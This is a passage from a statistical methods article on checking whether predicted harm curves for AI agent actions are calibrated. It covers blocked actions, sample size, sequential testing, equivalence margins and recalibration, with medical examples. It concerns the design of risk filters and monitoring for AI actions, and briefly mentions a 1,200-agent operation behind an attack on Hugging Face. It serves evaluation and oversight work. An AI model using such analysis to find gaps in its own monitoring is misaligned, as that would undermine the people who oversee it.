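The usual form of D-calibration also fails, because a rolled-back action will never cause the harm but is not censored either. In *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary D-calibration to the Aalen–Johansen estimate on data from breast cancer patients. That estimate is calibrated in large samples by construction, but the test suggested good calibration for deaths from breast cancer and poor calibration for other deaths.

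Their replacement divides the predicted cumulative incidence at the time of harm by its final value:

V = F(T | x) / F(∞ | x)

If an action's predicted incidence eventually reaches 5%, and harm occurs when the curve is at 2%, then V = 2%/5% = 0.4. Among actions that cause harm, V is uniform if the predictions are right, by the same argument as for D-calibration. For each event, the measure compares the distribution of V with a uniform distribution. Censored cases could still experience any of the events, so the measure divides each case among the events according to the predictions. This gives the measure the same weakness as D-calibration.

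The measure also assumes that one of the events will eventually happen and that follow-up lasts long enough for the curves to level off. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI actions, many of which will never cause harm or be rolled back. A second measure avoids them by comparing the average predicted incidence of each event with the Aalen–Johansen curve over time, much as Kaplan–Meier calibration does for a single event.

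Alberge and colleagues turned both measures into Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and applied them to six methods on American cancer registry data with three causes of death. The table shows how many of five runs passed. Each run used 10,000 training cases.

| Method | Passed the test on V | Passed the comparison with Aalen–Johansen |
|---|---|---|
| Aalen–Johansen estimate | 5 | 5 |
| Fine–Gray model | 1 | 5 |
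| Random survival forest | 4 | 2 |
| SurvivalBoost (decision trees) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepHit (neural network) | 0 | 0 |
| SurvTRACE (neural network) | 0 | 0 |

Both tests reject the two neural networks, whose average predictions were visibly far from the Aalen–Johansen curve. The tests give different results for the methods in between. The paper proves that the two measures are equivalent under mild conditions, but they cannot be equivalent in general. If half of the actions do harm only in the first month and half only in the third, a predictor that swaps the two groups' curves has the right average curve, yet all its values of V are close to 0 or 1.

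Alberge and colleagues warn that the tests have little power, and recommend the measures over the tests. But with 100,000 training cases, they found that some models failed the tests despite tiny errors. A Bonferroni correction for three events should lower the significance cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.017, but the paper describes raising it to 0.15. If the code does this, the tests would reject too many correct predictions.

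For four of the six methods, the error on the first measure was largest for the rarest cause of death, which matters to anyone predicting rare harms. The Fine–Gray model's error was 0.15 for that cause, compared with 0.05 and 0.12 for the other two. Both measures average over all cases, so evaluators still need to compare predicted and observed risk within groups.

### Blocked actions

A filter that blocks actions predicted to be dangerous also prevents the outcomes needed to check those predictions. Suppose the filter rejects every action with a predicted risk above 10%. In the record with three risk groups, the 1,000 actions with a mean prediction of 12% would never have run. The GND statistic for the remaining two groups is 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8 on two degrees of freedom, and the p-value rises from 0.038 to 0.15. The predictor underestimated risk in every group, but it now passes the test because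 the group with the strongest evidence of miscalibration is missing.

The filter also hides overestimates of risk. If the blocked actions had a true risk of 0.1%, the filter would be stopping useful work needlessly, and no observed outcome would reveal it. Without further information, the risk among blocked actions could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Coding blocked actions as harmless would make the predictor look far too cautious, since a group with a predicted risk of 12% would show no harm. Coding them as (0, 0), with no follow-up, has no effect on the Kaplan–Meier estimate but weakens the D-calibration test. It is better to leave them out and state that the result applies only to actions the filter allowed.

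Warnings can distort the record even if no action is blocked. When operators supervise an action more closely because its predicted risk is high, they may prevent the harm, and the prediction then looks like an overestimate. If an agent revises its plan after a warning, the revised plan is a new action and needs its own prediction.

### Ways to test the predictions for blocked actions

The most direct remedy is to save the predictions for a time without acting on them. Operators do not see the predicted risks, and actions run as they would have without the predictor, so the outcomes cover the whole range of predicted risks. The results carry over to later use only if the agents, their tasks and the other safeguards stay much the same. If 1,000 actions each have a predicted risk of 12%, letting them run means expecting 120 harms despite having recorded the risk beforehand. This may be acceptable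 if the harms are small and reversible, or if no one yet has reason to trust the predictor. It is hard to defend once the predictions have proved reliable, or when the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the test.

Randomised release exposes fewer people. The filter stays on, but evaluators randomly release a fixed share of the low-stakes actions it would have blocked. If the share is 10%, each released action represents ten that the filter would have blocked. This is the same weighting as in IPCW, except that evaluators know the probability exactly because they chose it. Suppose they release 100 of 1,000 such actions and 15 cause harm. The estimated risk is 15%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 22%. Releasing all 1,000 would have narrowed the interval to about 13% to 17%, but caused about 150 harms.

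The draw has to be random. If an operator can veto a release that looks alarming, the released actions will be safer than the rest. The results also apply only to the actions that were eligible. A predictor may be well calibrated for deleted files and badly calibrated for attacks on a power grid, and nobody should release such attacks to test it. Someone other than the developer should set the limit on severity, and whoever bears the consequences should know about the scheme and be able to get compensation.

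When the potential harm is severe, simulation is often the only way to observe what a blocked action would do. Evaluators run the action in an isolated copy of its environment and record whether it causes harm there. The copy needs to respond as the real system would, and the agent needs to behave as it would outside the simulation. Harms that depend on people or take weeks to develop are difficult to reproduce. Evaluators can check the simulation by also running actions that the filter allowed and comparing the simulated harm rate with the real one. Good agreement at predicted risks of 2% and 5% is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee agreement at 40%. Simulating a blocked action carries less ethical risk than releasing it, if the isolation holds.

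Counterfactual validation uses no new actions. It estimates what the blocked actions would have done from similar actions that ran. In the notation of causal inference, the target is

E[Y(run) | X]

where Y(run) is the outcome, 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, if someone lets the action run, and X is its features. Sperrin and colleagues set out what such estimates require in medicine, where the question is a patient's risk with or without a treatment. There must be no unmeasured confounding, meaning no unrecorded factor that influences both who gets the treatment and who falls ill. If the estimated effect comes from another population, it must also apply to the patients at hand. Their more flexible models need a correct diagram of causes and effects as well, and they say it remains to be verified whether their conditions are sufficient.

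Ignoring these conditions can reverse a conclusion. Sperrin and colleagues note that prediction models commonly estimate the effect of blood pressure drugs in the wrong direction. Doctors prescribe the drugs to people at higher risk, so the drugs can appear to harm the patients who take them. Similarly, closely supervised AI actions could have more recorded harms than unsupervised ones simply because operators chose to supervise the dangerous actions.

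If a filter blocks every action with a predicted risk above 10%, no action at 12% has ever run, so there are no similar cases to learn from. Comparison becomes possible if the threshold was higher last year, if different customers used different thresholds, or if people sometimes overrode the filter. Overrides are the weakest of these sources because people tend to release an action when they know something reassuring about it, which makes the estimated risk too low. An evaluator can extend the calibration curve slightly past the threshold, from 10% to perhaps 11%, but the further the curve is extended, the more the estimate depends on its assumed shape. Extending the curve is safe in itself, but relying on it to loosen a filter could put people at risk.

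## How many actions and how much follow-up a test needs

A predictor can pass a test because the record is too small to reveal its errors. The record of 1,000 actions, for example, is compatible with predicted risks of both 5% and 8%. Evaluators can avoid an uninformative pass by calculating the test's power before collecting data. Power is the probability that the test rejects a prediction that is wrong by a stated amount, and a common target is 80%.

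### Harms matter more than actions

Suppose the predicted risk is p₀ = 5%, the true risk is p₁ = 7.5%, and evaluators follow n actions for the full 90 days. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the prediction if the observed risk is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true risk has to lie a further 0.842 standard errors beyond the cut-off:

p₁ − p₀ = 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

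Solving for n gives

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² = [(0.427 + 0.222) / 0.025]² = 674

The table repeats the calculation for lower risks.

| Predicted risk | True risk | Actions needed | Expected harms if the prediction is right | Expected harms at the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 674 | 34 | 51 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3,500 | 35 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 35,700 | 36 | 54 |
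| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 | 10 | 20 |

In the first three rows, the true risk is 1.5 times the prediction. The number of actions needed grows 53-fold, but the number of harms hardly changes, because the relative error of a low observed risk is about 1/√(number of harms). With 50 harms, the relative error is 14%, so a 95% interval extends about 28% to each side. Narrowing the interval to 10% on each side takes about 380 harms, or 380,000 actions if the risk is 0.1%.

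The formula is only approximate with so few harms. With 9,900 actions and a predicted risk of 0.1%, an exact test would reject the prediction as too low only if 17 or more harms occurred. If the true risk is 0.2%, that happens 77% of the time. Raising the power to 80% takes about 11,300 actions.

A large record can therefore contain little information. One of the medical datasets that Rahman and colleagues used covered 1,504 heart patients with a median follow-up of more than six years, but only 84 had the event.

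### Correcting for incomplete follow-up

The 1,000 incompletely followed actions are about as informative as 700 fully followed ones, because 700 would give the same standard error (0.92 percentage points, from the Greenwood variance):

0.0631 × 0.9369 / 0.0092² ≈ 700

Each action is worth about 0.7 of a fully followed one. To detect a true risk of 7.5% with the same pattern of follow-up, evaluators would need

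674 / 0.70 ≈ 960 actions

Censoring removed 46% of the 90-day outcomes but only 30% of the information, because the censored actions still contributed 30 or 60 days of follow-up each. If outcomes are missing only because of a data cut-off, evaluators who cannot find another 290 actions can instead wait for the remaining follow-up.

### What zero harms can rule out

A record with no harms can show only that a predicted risk is too high, not too low. If n fully followed actions each have a risk of p, the probability that none causes harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/p, so zero harms in n actions rule out risks above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk of 5% takes 59 harmless actions, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

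Suppose a predictor gives 1,000 actions a risk of 0.1% each and none causes harm. The upper limit is 0.3%, so the true risk could still be nearly three times the prediction.

With incomplete follow-up, the size of a test should be measured by E, the expected number of recorded harms calculated from the saved curves, rather than by the number of actions. If the true hazard is θ times the predicted hazard, the probability of seeing no harm is about e^(−θE), so seeing none rules out values of θ above 3/E with about 95% confidence. For example, 10,000 actions with a predicted 90-day risk of 0.1% and a constant hazard have E = 3.3 after 30 days. If none has caused harm by then, the hazard in those 30 days was probably less than 0.9 times the prediction. This result does not test the predictions for days 31 to 90.

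### Sample sizes for a calibration curve

Checking the average risk requires fewer observed harms than checking whether the predictor is right across its whole range. For models that predict medical events, a common rule of thumb is that a validation study needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. This comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models on samples drawn repeatedly from a large dataset.

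Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that such rules are unreliable because precision also depends on how widely the predictions vary. For a model of deterioration in patients with covid-19, they calculated that a study needed 949 patients and 408 events. When they simulated studies of 100 patients in which the model was perfectly calibrated, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 30% among patients with a predicted risk below 5%.

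For censored outcomes there is no simple formula, so Riley, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size calculations for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, use simulation. Their method requires the following inputs:

- the horizon
- the distribution of the model's predictions in the new population
- the overall risk by the horizon, and how events are spread over time
- how many cases will be censored and when
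- a target standard error for the calibration slope

The analyst picks a sample size and simulates many datasets in which the model is well calibrated. In each one, the analyst calculates pseudo-values, fits the calibration slope and records its standard error. If the average standard error is above the target, the analyst tries a larger sample. Finally, the analyst plots the simulated calibration curves and checks that they vary little at the predicted risks that matter for decisions.

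Riley and colleagues suggest starting with a standard error of 0.051, which gives an interval of 0.9 to 1.1 around a slope of 1. They applied the method to a model for the three-year risk of a recurrent blood clot, with an overall risk of 17% and 72% of patients censored before three years. A standard error of 0.051 required 14,250 patients and about 1,430 events. Doubling the width of the interval reduced this to 3,600 patients and 365 events. They considered this the minimum because the curves were still fairly precise at risks below 20%, where doctors make decisions.

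Censoring greatly increased the number of patients needed. If only 50% were censored, 2,400 patients would be enough for the wider interval. A formula for fully observed outcomes gave 1,203, a third of the number needed with 72% censoring. The timing of events also mattered. With 3,600 patients, the standard error was 0.102 under a constant hazard, 0.076 if most events came in the first year and 0.13 if most came in the third. Because the required sample grows with the square of the standard error, roughly 2,000 patients would be needed if most events came early and 5,800 if most came late. Late events require a larger sample because few patients are still under observation when they occur.

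Rare outcomes need very large samples. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* used the simulation method with 20% censoring and calculated a required sample of about 24,000 women and 264 events. For heart valve failure, treated as a yes-or-no outcome with a risk of 1.8%, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) calculated 9,835 patients and 177 events in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*.

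For AI actions, evaluators can take the distribution of predictions from the saved curves instead of guessing it. The spread of harms over time is harder to know in advance, so they should try several versions, including one in which harms occur late.

### Actions that share a cause

All these sample sizes assume that actions cause harm independently of one another. If actions come in clusters, such as all the actions of one training run, evaluators need to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

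design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of actions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two actions in the same cluster. With ρ = 0.05 and a 5% risk, one harmful action in a run raises the chance that any other given action in it is harmful to 9.75%. That seems modest, but if each run contains 20 actions, the design effect is

1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

and 674 actions become 1,314. With the earlier pattern of incomplete follow-up as well, the total is about 1,900.

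Adding actions to an existing cluster soon adds little information. A cluster of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ independent actions, which is 20 in this example. A single operation with 1,200 agents, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, would therefore provide no more information than 20 unrelated actions. Observing many runs, tasks and target systems is better than observing a few at length.

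The correlation ρ is hard to estimate from a few dozen harms, so evaluators can plan for several values instead. With runs of 20 actions, a test would need about 800 actions if ρ is 0.01 and about 3,200 if ρ is 0.2.

### Checks before day 90

Evaluators may not want to wait until the actions are 90 days old. If the oldest action is 60 days old, the Kaplan–Meier curve stops at day 60. Estimating the 90-day risk then requires a model, such as one that assumes the hazard will stay constant. Without a model, evaluators can still test earlier points on the same predicted curves, such as the 1.7% at day 30 and 3.4% at day 60 in the constant-hazard example.

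Early checks need more actions because fewer harms have occurred by then. If the true hazard is 1.5 times the predicted hazard throughout, a test needs about 2,120 actions to reach 80% power at day 30, 1,070 at day 60 and 720 at day 90, assuming full follow-up to the day of the check.

An early check also misses any error that appears later. Suppose the hazard matches the prediction for 60 days and then triples, perhaps because stolen passwords take two months to reach a buyer. The true 90-day risk is 8.2%, but the predictions for days 30 and 60 are exactly right, so no sample size would reveal the problem at those dates.

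### When the AI system changes

The actions with the longest follow-up are also the oldest, and they may come from an AI system that is no longer in use. Suppose a record contains 500 actions by an old version with a 90-day risk of 5%, all followed for 90 days, and 500 by a new version with a risk of 10%, followed for 30 days. Assume constant hazards. After day 30, the Kaplan–Meier estimate uses only the old version, so the pooled estimate is

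1 − 0.974 × 0.966 = 5.8%

The average risk of the two versions is 7.5%, but the version in use has a risk of 10%. Evaluators should therefore estimate risk separately for each version, even though the new version has no 90-day result yet.

Cancer researchers face a similar problem when treatments improve. Booth and colleagues describe period analysis, which uses only follow-up from a recent calendar period. Recently diagnosed patients provide the data for estimating the hazard in the first years after diagnosis, and patients diagnosed long ago provide the data for later years. A shorter period gives a more current estimate but contains fewer events.

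Period analysis could help if the surroundings change, for example because companies improve their defenses, since such changes can affect both old and new actions. It is less suited to a change of AI model, because a new version does not alter the actions the old one has already taken. The late hazard of those actions may therefore not apply to the new version's actions.

### Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

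Evaluators who test the record every month have several chances to reject a correct prediction. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the overall false-alarm rate when researchers test accumulating data at equal intervals, each time at the 5% level.

| Number of looks | Overall false-alarm rate | Level per look that keeps it at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
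| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate for five repeated looks is lower because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. With unlimited looks, a false alarm becomes certain. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, gives 19% for five looks, but 19% is Pocock's figure for ten.

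Pocock's example of the problem is a trial comparing two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last of five looks, tumors had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, the cutoff for each of five looks, so he called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

### Group-sequential limits

One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. Pocock's limits apply the same level every time. O'Brien and Fleming's limits are very strict at first and relax as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the formula for the latter:

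limit at look k = c / √Iₖ

where Iₖ is the information collected so far and c is a constant that sets the overall error rate. For five equally spaced looks, a test rejects if its result, measured in standard errors, exceeds these limits:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Evaluators can detect a large error sooner with Pocock's limits. They lose less power with O'Brien–Fleming limits if they reach the last look, since the limit there is 2.04, close to the usual 1.96. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one interim look with these limits raised the maximum sample size by 0.4% to 3.8%.

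The looks at the data don't have to be equally spaced. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers can change their number and timing if they have fixed a spending function, a rule for how much of the 5% error rate to use as information accumulates.

For calibration, evaluators can repeat the comparison of recorded with expected harms at each look, in the form

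Z = (O − E) / √E

where O and E are the recorded and expected harms so far. Trial researchers call this a one-sample log-rank test and use it to compare a single group of patients with a reference curve. It doesn't need any action to have reached day 90. E also measures the information: if the predictions are right, the correlation between two looks is the square root of the ratio of their values of E. *Combining Adaptive Seamless Phase II/III Designs and Group Sequential Analysis* (2026) uses the same relationship for log-rank tests that compare two treatments.

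Suppose the 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 5% all started on the same day.

| Look | Recorded harms | Expected harms | Share of final information | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 20 | 16.9 | 44% | 0.75 |
| Day 60 | 36 | 30.1 | 78% | 1.07 |
| Day 90 | 48 | 38.6 | 100% | 1.52 |

Pocock's limit for three looks is 2.29, so the prediction passes at each look. That limit assumes equally spaced looks, but Pocock found that small departures from equal spacing matter little. A spending function is safer when the spacing is more uneven.

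The test treats the reference curve as exact. This is correct for a saved prediction, because the curve is the claim under test, but wrong if evaluators compare a new AI system with a curve estimated from an old system's record. *Correcting for sampling variability in maximum likelihood-based one-sample log-rank tests* (2025) warns that ignoring the uncertainty in such a curve can raise the false-alarm rate far above its intended level, and develops a correction.

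### Tests that allow a look at any time

Unlike group-sequential methods, anytime-valid tests don't require a plan or a maximum amount of data. They use e-values, which are numbers that can't be negative and that average at most 1 if the predictions are right. An e-value works like the running total of a bet against the predictor at fair odds, where the evaluator starts with $1 and stakes everything on each new outcome. If the predictions are right, the chance of the total ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Evaluators can therefore check the total after every action and reject the predictor as soon as it reaches that amount.

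Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the bet for a yes-or-no outcome. If the predicted risk is p and the evaluator suspects that it is really q, each action multiplies the total by

- q/p if it causes harm
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not

With p = 5% and q = 7.5%, the factors are 1.5 for a harm and 0.974 for no harm. Their average under the prediction is 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.95 × 0.974 = 1, as required. After 1,000 actions with complete follow-up and 75 harms, the product of the factors is about 310, and evaluators would have rejected the prediction long before then. With 63 harms, the product is only 1.7.

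If the true risk is 7.5%, the total reaches 20 after roughly 550 actions on average. But evaluators must be ready to follow about 800 for an 80% chance of reaching it, compared with about 540 for a single test that looks only for underestimated risk. To detect overestimates too, they can place a second bet with q below p and average the two totals, since an average of e-values is also an e-value.

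Henzi and colleagues learn q from the data instead of fixing it, so their test doesn't require choosing risk groups. In their simulations, it had less power than the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test. They also applied both tests to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, where the ordinary test gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for the same predictions, depending on the grouping.

Waiting 90 days for each outcome also means that new predictions arrive before evaluators know how the last ones turned out. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) develop e-values for delayed outcomes. These e-values test whether outcomes are uniform on the scale of the predicted distribution, as D-calibration does. With one forecast a day and a 90-day delay, the method runs 90 separate bets, each using every 90th forecast. The test can reject at any time, but only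 if the average of the highest totals these bets have reached is at least about 245, instead of 20. Such a test would need a very long record.

They also describe a weather forecaster whose predictions are too high for half of the year and too low for the other half. A test at the end of the year may find nothing because the errors cancel, while an evaluator who monitors throughout can detect that the early predictions are too high. The same could happen when developers replace an AI model halfway through a record.

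*The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) presents an anytime-valid test for comparing two groups with censored data. In simulations, the test rejected the null hypothesis in much the same cases as O'Brien–Fleming limits, and researchers could extend a promising study without losing error control. It could compare two versions of an AI system, but it does not check either version against its predicted curves.

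There does not seem to be a published anytime-valid test designed for the calibration of censored harm curves. One can be built from the same parts, by betting on each day of follow-up instead of on the 90-day outcome. A saved curve gives the probability of harm on each day for an action that has caused none so far, and the outcome is known a day later, apart from reporting delay. When follow-up ends, the betting on that action simply stops. If the evaluator suspects that the true hazard is θ times the predicted one, the total is approximately

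θ^O × e^(−(θ − 1)E)

where O and E are again the recorded and expected harms. For the 1,000 actions with incomplete follow-up and θ = 1.5, this gives

1.5⁴⁸ × e^(−0.5 × 38.6) = 1.2

which is almost no evidence against the prediction. If the true hazard really were 1.5 times the predicted one, the total would reach 20 after about 42 recorded harms on average.

This test requires independent censoring, and it is very sensitive to harms that share a cause. Eight harms from a single incident would multiply the total by 1.5⁸ ≈ 26, enough to reject a correct predictor. Counting each incident once avoids this, but then the predictions must also be for incidents rather than individual harms.

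## Reading a pass or a failure, and recalibrating

A calibration test checks only for evidence against the predictions, so a pass may just mean that there was too little data to provide any.

Some published passes are hard to believe. *A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* tested a Chinese risk score on Americans. The Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value was 0.577, although the condition was 1.514 times as common as predicted. The paper attributes this to the test's limited power to detect an error in the overall level. But with that ratio, a statistic as low as the reported 6.6 is possible only if about 25 cases or fewer were expected. If more were expected, the analysts must have run the test on something other than the original predictions.

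A pass can also depend on how the analyst runs the test. Henzi and colleagues ran the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in different ways on the same predictions, and only about half of the versions rejected the predictions at the 5% level.

### Testing whether the error is within a margin

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Evaluators first state the largest error they would tolerate, the margin δ. The hypothesis they try to reject is that the error is at least that large:

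|true risk − predicted risk| ≥ δ

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the predictor's miscalibration is at least δ. Rejecting it shows that the predictor is calibrated to within δ. *Testing equivalence to binary generalized linear models with application to logistic regression* (2026) develops such a test for models of yes-or-no outcomes.

For one risk group, evaluators can use two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One must rule out a true risk of p − δ or less, and the other a true risk of p + δ or more. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the true risk lies between p − δ and p + δ. The method also works with censored records, because the interval can be calculated from the Kaplan–Meier estimate and its Greenwood variance.

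With a margin of 2 points, a prediction of 5% is close enough if the true risk lies between 3% and 7%. The 95% interval for the 1,000 actions runs from 4.5% to 8.1%. It includes 5%, so the record does not rule out the prediction, but it extends past 7%, so the record is not enough to confirm that the prediction is within the margin. The 90% interval, from 4.8% to 7.8%, leads to the same conclusion. The record does rule out a true risk of 3% or less, but not one of 7% or more (one-sided p = 0.23).

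The table compares this record with three hypothetical ones that have complete follow-up.

| Record | Observed risk | 95% interval | Is exactly 5% refuted? | Is the error shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actions, incomplete follow-up | 6.3% | 4.5% to 8.1% | No | No |
| 10,000 actions | 5.0% | 4.6% to 5.4% | No | Yes |
| 1,000,000 actions | 5.1% | 5.06% to 5.14% | Yes | Yes |
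| 1,000 actions | 10.0% | 8.1% to 11.9% | Yes | No |

An ordinary test would pass both the small record and the informative one, and would fail both the record with a trivial error and the one with a serious error. The equivalence test distinguishes between the records in each pair.

Confirming a prediction takes more data than failing to refute it. If the true risk is exactly 5%, the number of fully followed actions needed for an 80% chance of confirming it within 2 points is

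n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,020

or about 1,450 with the earlier pattern of incomplete follow-up. If the true risk is 6%, the prediction is still within the margin, but confirming that takes about 3,500 fully followed actions because the true risk is only 1 point from the limit.

### Choosing the margin

Evaluators should choose the margin δ based on the decision that depends on the prediction, and fix it before they see the outcomes. If a filter blocks actions above a predicted risk of 10%, an error of 2 percentage points can change the decision for an action at 9% but not for one at 1%. When only underestimates are dangerous, it is enough to rule out a true risk above p + δ, where p is the predicted risk.

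A margin in percentage points is too wide for low risks. In the record with three groups, the group with a predicted risk of 2% has a 90% interval from 1.8% to 3.8%. The whole interval is within 2 points of the prediction, although the true risk could be nearly twice the predicted risk.

A margin for the observed-to-expected ratio avoids this. Suppose evaluators accept ratios between 0.67 and 1.5. Across all 3,000 actions in that record, the ratio is 1.27, with a 90% interval from 1.11 to 1.42. The predictor fails the ordinary test because the interval excludes 1, but it passes the equivalence test for its average error. Both results are correct, and a report should include both.

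To check the whole range of predictions, evaluators can draw a confidence band around the calibration curve and see whether the entire band lies within the margin. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) construct such bands for yes-or-no outcomes, assuming only that the true risk never falls as the predicted risk rises. They use these bands, which are valid at any sample size, for what they call inverted goodness-of-fit tests. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes a similar reversed test for a wider class of outcomes. Neither method was designed for censored records.

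### A tiny p-value with a modest error

In the record of a million actions, a gap of 0.1 points gives a p-value of about 0.000005. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be too small to matter.

*The C-index illusion*, a preprint by da Silva and Alvares (2026), reports a more extreme case. It reproduced published survival models of hard-drive failure, default on peer-to-peer loans and users leaving online communities. All seven models tested failed D-calibration, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁷ or smaller. A Cox model of hard-drive failure had a C-index of 0.96 but a D-calibration p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³⁶.

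That p-value suggests a useless model, but its errors at fixed horizons were moderate.

| Horizon | Mean predicted risk | Observed risk | O/E | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.1% | 4.3% | 1.37 | 1.8 points |
| 24 months | 8.3% | 9.6% | 1.16 | 2.1 points |
| 36 months | 12.4% | 14.6% | 1.17 | 2.5 points |

The ICI, the average distance between predicted and observed risk, is about 2 percentage points. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the predictions are used. It might be good enough for ordering three years of spare drives, but at 12 months the model missed more than a quarter of the failures.

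The p-value is so small mainly because the record covered about 18,000 drives. The D-calibration bins were off by 1.8 percentage points on average, and the p-value corresponds to a test statistic of roughly 660. If the record had covered only 180 drives, with the same percentage in each bin, the statistic would have been 6.6 and the p-value about 0.7, so the model would have passed.

The result has several limits. Da Silva and Alvares tested the model on the same drives they had used to fit it. They planned a test on separate drives but could not run it, because the model failed to converge on the smaller training set. In-sample testing usually makes a model look better, so this one would probably have failed on new drives too. D-calibration also assumes independent (or non-informative) censoring. The fixed-horizon figures depend less on this assumption because no drive was censored before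 36 months. Finally, the data included all failed drives but only healthy drives more than seven years old, so the risks do not describe ordinary drives.

### Passing overall and failing in subgroups

A predictor can pass an equivalence test and still be wrong about every action. One example is the earlier mix of actions with true risks of 1% and 9%, all predicted at 5%, but now with 10,000 actions and full follow-up.

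| Group | Actions | Harms | Observed risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Safer half | 5,000 | 50 | 1.0% | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| Riskier half | 5,000 | 450 | 9.0% | 8.2% to 9.8% |

The overall interval lies well inside the 2-point margin, but both halves are off by 4 points. Collecting more actions would only make the overall result look more secure.

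If evaluators test 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level, a perfect predictor has a 64% chance of failing at least one. They therefore need to test only a few subgroups, named in advance, and correct the significance level for the number of tests.

A search can find subgroups that nobody thought of. Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction*, use a quarter of the test data to look for the worst-calibrated region. They form many random weighted sums of the features and search each for the range of values where calibration is worst, with a minimum size for the region. They then measure calibration in that region on the other three quarters, so the search does not exaggerate the error. This method needs a large dataset. With fewer than 1,000 cases, the worst region sometimes contained nobody in the three quarters used for measurement,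 so they used only their 10 larger datasets.

### Shifting the baseline hazard

A predictor may fail the test because of problems in the record rather than in its predictions. Evaluators should check for unreported harms, linked actions and dependent censoring before recalibrating, because adjusting a good predictor to fit a misleading record could make it dangerous.

If the record is sound and the predictor is wrong by a similar factor everywhere, the simplest repair is to multiply every predicted hazard by a constant θ. The new survival curve is

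S_new(t | x) = S(t | x)^θ

and θ can be estimated as the ratio of recorded to expected harms. For the 1,000 actions, θ = 48/38.6 = 1.24, and the predicted risk rises from 5% to

1 − 0.95^1.24 = 6.2%

For the three risk groups, the intercept found earlier corresponds to θ = 1.28. It changes the predictions from 2%, 5% and 12% to 2.6%, 6.4% and 15.1%, very close to the observed 2.8%, 6.3% and 15.0%.

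This repair leaves the ranking of actions at every date unchanged, so it doesn't reduce discrimination. It also needs little data because it estimates only one number. But with 48 harms, the 95% interval for θ runs from about 0.94 to 1.65, which includes 1, so the change might make a good prediction worse.

A constant factor cannot correct the spread of the predictions or their timing. The corresponding correction for a yes-or-no outcome is a shift in the intercept. In the American test of the Chinese risk score, this shift brought the observed-to-expected ratio from 1.514 to 1.000. Adding a constant to every log-odds does not change the calibration slope, so the slope must have stayed at 0.67, with the high predicted risks still too high relative to the low ones.

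Developers can correct the timing with a separate factor for each period. For the 1,000 actions, the factors would be 1.18, 1.21 and 1.43, but each is estimated from only 12 to 20 harms. They can also use a separate factor for each known subgroup. For the groups with true risks of 1% and 9%, the right factors are about 0.2 and 1.8. In a record of 1,000 actions, however, the safer half would have about five harms, so its estimated factor can easily be double or half the correct value.

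### Isotonic survival regression

Isotonic regression is a more flexible repair that keeps the predictor's ranking and learns new probabilities from the data. It fits the best curve that never decreases. Suppose three equally large groups have predicted risks of 2%, 3% and 4% and observed risks of 1%, 4% and 3%. The last two observed risks are in the wrong order, so the method pools those groups and assigns 3.5% to both.

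Jain, Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Isotonic Survival Regression*, extend this to whole survival curves. They start with a deep Cox model, a neural network that gives each case one risk score r. On a separate calibration set, they choose a function f that never rises with time or with the risk score and minimizes

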